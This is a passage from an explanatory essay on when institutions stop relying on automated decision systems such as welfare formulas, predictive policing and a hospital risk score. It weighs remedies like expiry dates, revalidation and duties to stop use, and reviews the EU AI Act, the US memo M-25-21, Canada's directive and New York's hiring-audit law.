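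Lawsuits were the slowest route. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care budgets had been cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. Courts also rule on whether a system is lawful, not whether it is still worth following. The judgments against the Arkansas and Idaho formulas concerned proper procedure, and a Dutch court stopped a welfare-fraud system in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy. Courts may therefore leave an inaccurate formula in place if the state introduced it by the proper procedure.

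Institutions dropped systems faster when the people affected knew about them. Students could see their grades, and anyone on Twitter could upload photographs to see how the software cropped them. People scored by the police or a welfare office often don't know they have been scored. Pittsburgh tried predictive policing for more than a year before the public learned of it.

Johnson and colleagues looked for public campaigns, so they would have missed systems that officials dropped quietly. Joanna Redden and colleagues looked for cancellations instead, and in *Automating Public Services* (2022) they identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason, in about half the cases, was that the agency itself doubted the system's effectiveness. Protests, press investigations and legal action were also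 common, and many cases involved several of these. So institutions sometimes stop deferring without a scandal. Neither study can show how often, because nobody knows how many systems agencies were using.

Most of these cases also do not involve a justification that had lapsed. The exam formula was in use for less than a week, and critics argued that many of the other systems should never have been introduced. Publicity works best when a journalist can describe the harm through one person's story, which is seldom possible when a score gradually becomes less reliable.

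In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, owners who dropped a system did not reconsider past decisions made with it. The English exam boards were an exception and replaced the formula's grades with teachers' assessments. Vendors could also keep operating elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker changed its name to Geolitica and continued to sell to other cities.

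### Four remedies

An institution that does not want to wait for a scandal has several options, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason with an expiry date | A forgotten reason, or a use that the original evidence does not cover | Managers renew it without looking, or a good system expires because nobody had time to review it |
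| Scheduled revalidation | A system that has become less accurate | The institution has too few cases to detect the change |
| Routine decisions without the tool | An alternative that has become better, or staff who are losing their skill | Some decisions may be worse in the meantime |
| A duty to stop use | An institution that knows a system has failed but keeps it | Nobody is ready to take over the work |

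The hypothetical hospital could write down its reason for relying on the score in a single paragraph. It would record which version of the score the 2012 trial tested, what the trial compared it with, and which decision the trial covered. It would give a date after which the wards must stop using the score unless a new test supports it. A manager who wanted to use the score to send patients home would then see that the trial had not covered that decision.

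The expiry date means that supporters must persuade the hospital to continue, rather than critics having to persuade it to stop. Experience with laws suggests this has some effect. Since 1977 Texas has set expiry dates for most of its state agencies, which close unless the legislature renews them, usually every 12 years. Most survive, often with changes, but the state has abolished around 40. But renewal can become a habit. In 2001 the US Congress gave some new surveillance powers an end date of 2005, then postponed it repeatedly until the powers lapsed in 2020.

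How often to revalidate depends on how quickly evidence builds up. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its score has slipped from 80% to 72%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical confidence, it needs about 210 patients who suddenly got worse. It has 100 a year, so an annual review would probably miss the drop. Ten similar hospitals could pool their results and reach 210 in less than three months, though the pooled figure might hide a problem at one of them.

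Revalidation of this kind measures only how well the score performs. Making some decisions without the score, as on the Polish colonoscopy centres' "off" days, would also test how well nurses judge without it. So would having nurses record their judgements before they see the score. Recording judgements is safer for patients, but it keeps nurses' skills in practice only if they take the exercise seriously.

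A duty to stop using a tool has little force if the institution cannot manage without it. When courts ruled against automated home-care assessments, officials had to quickly set up another process and train people to do the assessments. Johnson and colleagues recommend that institutions plan and budget for a replacement before they need one. In a hospital, the replacement is nurses who have kept their skills, which is a second reason to have them practice regularly without the score.

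Of the four remedies, writing down the reason for relying on a system takes the least effort. It also makes the others easier, because a tester needs to know what the system was supposed to do and what it was supposed to improve on. But a written reason is of little use alone. The Labor Department wrote down the purpose of worker profiling and advised states to review their models, yet more than half the states left theirs unrevised.

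### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires versions of several of these remedies for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, welfare and policing. Developers must design systems so that people can oversee them, and must help those people stay aware of automation bias. They must also collect data on how a system performs throughout its life, and have it assessed again after a substantial modification. Organisations that use a system must assign competent people to oversee it. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or basic rights.

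The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Either way, the duties are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

Two features of the EU AI Act limit its effect on reliance that is no longer justified. Systems on the market before its duties start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system, the kind whose supporting evidence is most likely to be out of date. The duty to suspend a system also depends on danger, so a tool that staff could now outperform would not trigger it if the tool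 were no more dangerous than before.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. Agencies were given a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Of the three sets of rules, this one is the clearest about stopping, but it applies only to the federal government.

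Canadian federal departments have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. They must publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it, update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes, and monitor outcomes. A person must have the final say in decisions with the greatest impact. As first issued, the directive did not cover systems that departments had developed or bought before it took effect.

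### Do such duties work?

The best evidence so far, from New York City, is discouraging. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish the results. For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers, and the students found them for 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and those that decide they aren't have nothing to publish. In December 2025 the state's comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

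Even full compliance would have only partly shown whether reliance on the tools was still justified. The audits compare how often a tool selects men and women, or members of different ethnic groups. A tool that chose applicants at random would do well on this test, although employers would have no good reason to use it.

Duties seem to work better when they name a specific task and a deadline. When the American transplant network made hospitals correct Black patients' waiting times, thousands of patients gained credit. An outsider could check whether a hospital had gone through its list. The Labor Department's advice to reassess models every three years came with no such list, and nobody was checking. But two examples can't establish a rule, and the hospitals were correcting a known error, which is easier than looking for an unknown one.

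Many laws rely on a person to oversee the system. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Experiments find that people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, and a person formally in charge can take the blame for its errors. Requiring oversight may then do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that its form of oversight has worked in tests. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, since they corrected many faulty scores, but they had information that the software had misread, which most overseers lack.

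A similar objection to scheduled reviews is that they become a formality, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. The renewal rate cannot show whether this has happened. If a committee renews all 50 systems it reviews in a year, the systems may all be sound, or the committee may be approving them without checking.

Testing reviewers can show whether they would notice a failing system. Airports test luggage screeners by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. A regulator could likewise slip results from a deliberately weakened model into the files that a hospital committee reviews. If the committee renewed that model too, its other 50 renewals would be poor evidence that the hospital's systems still worked.
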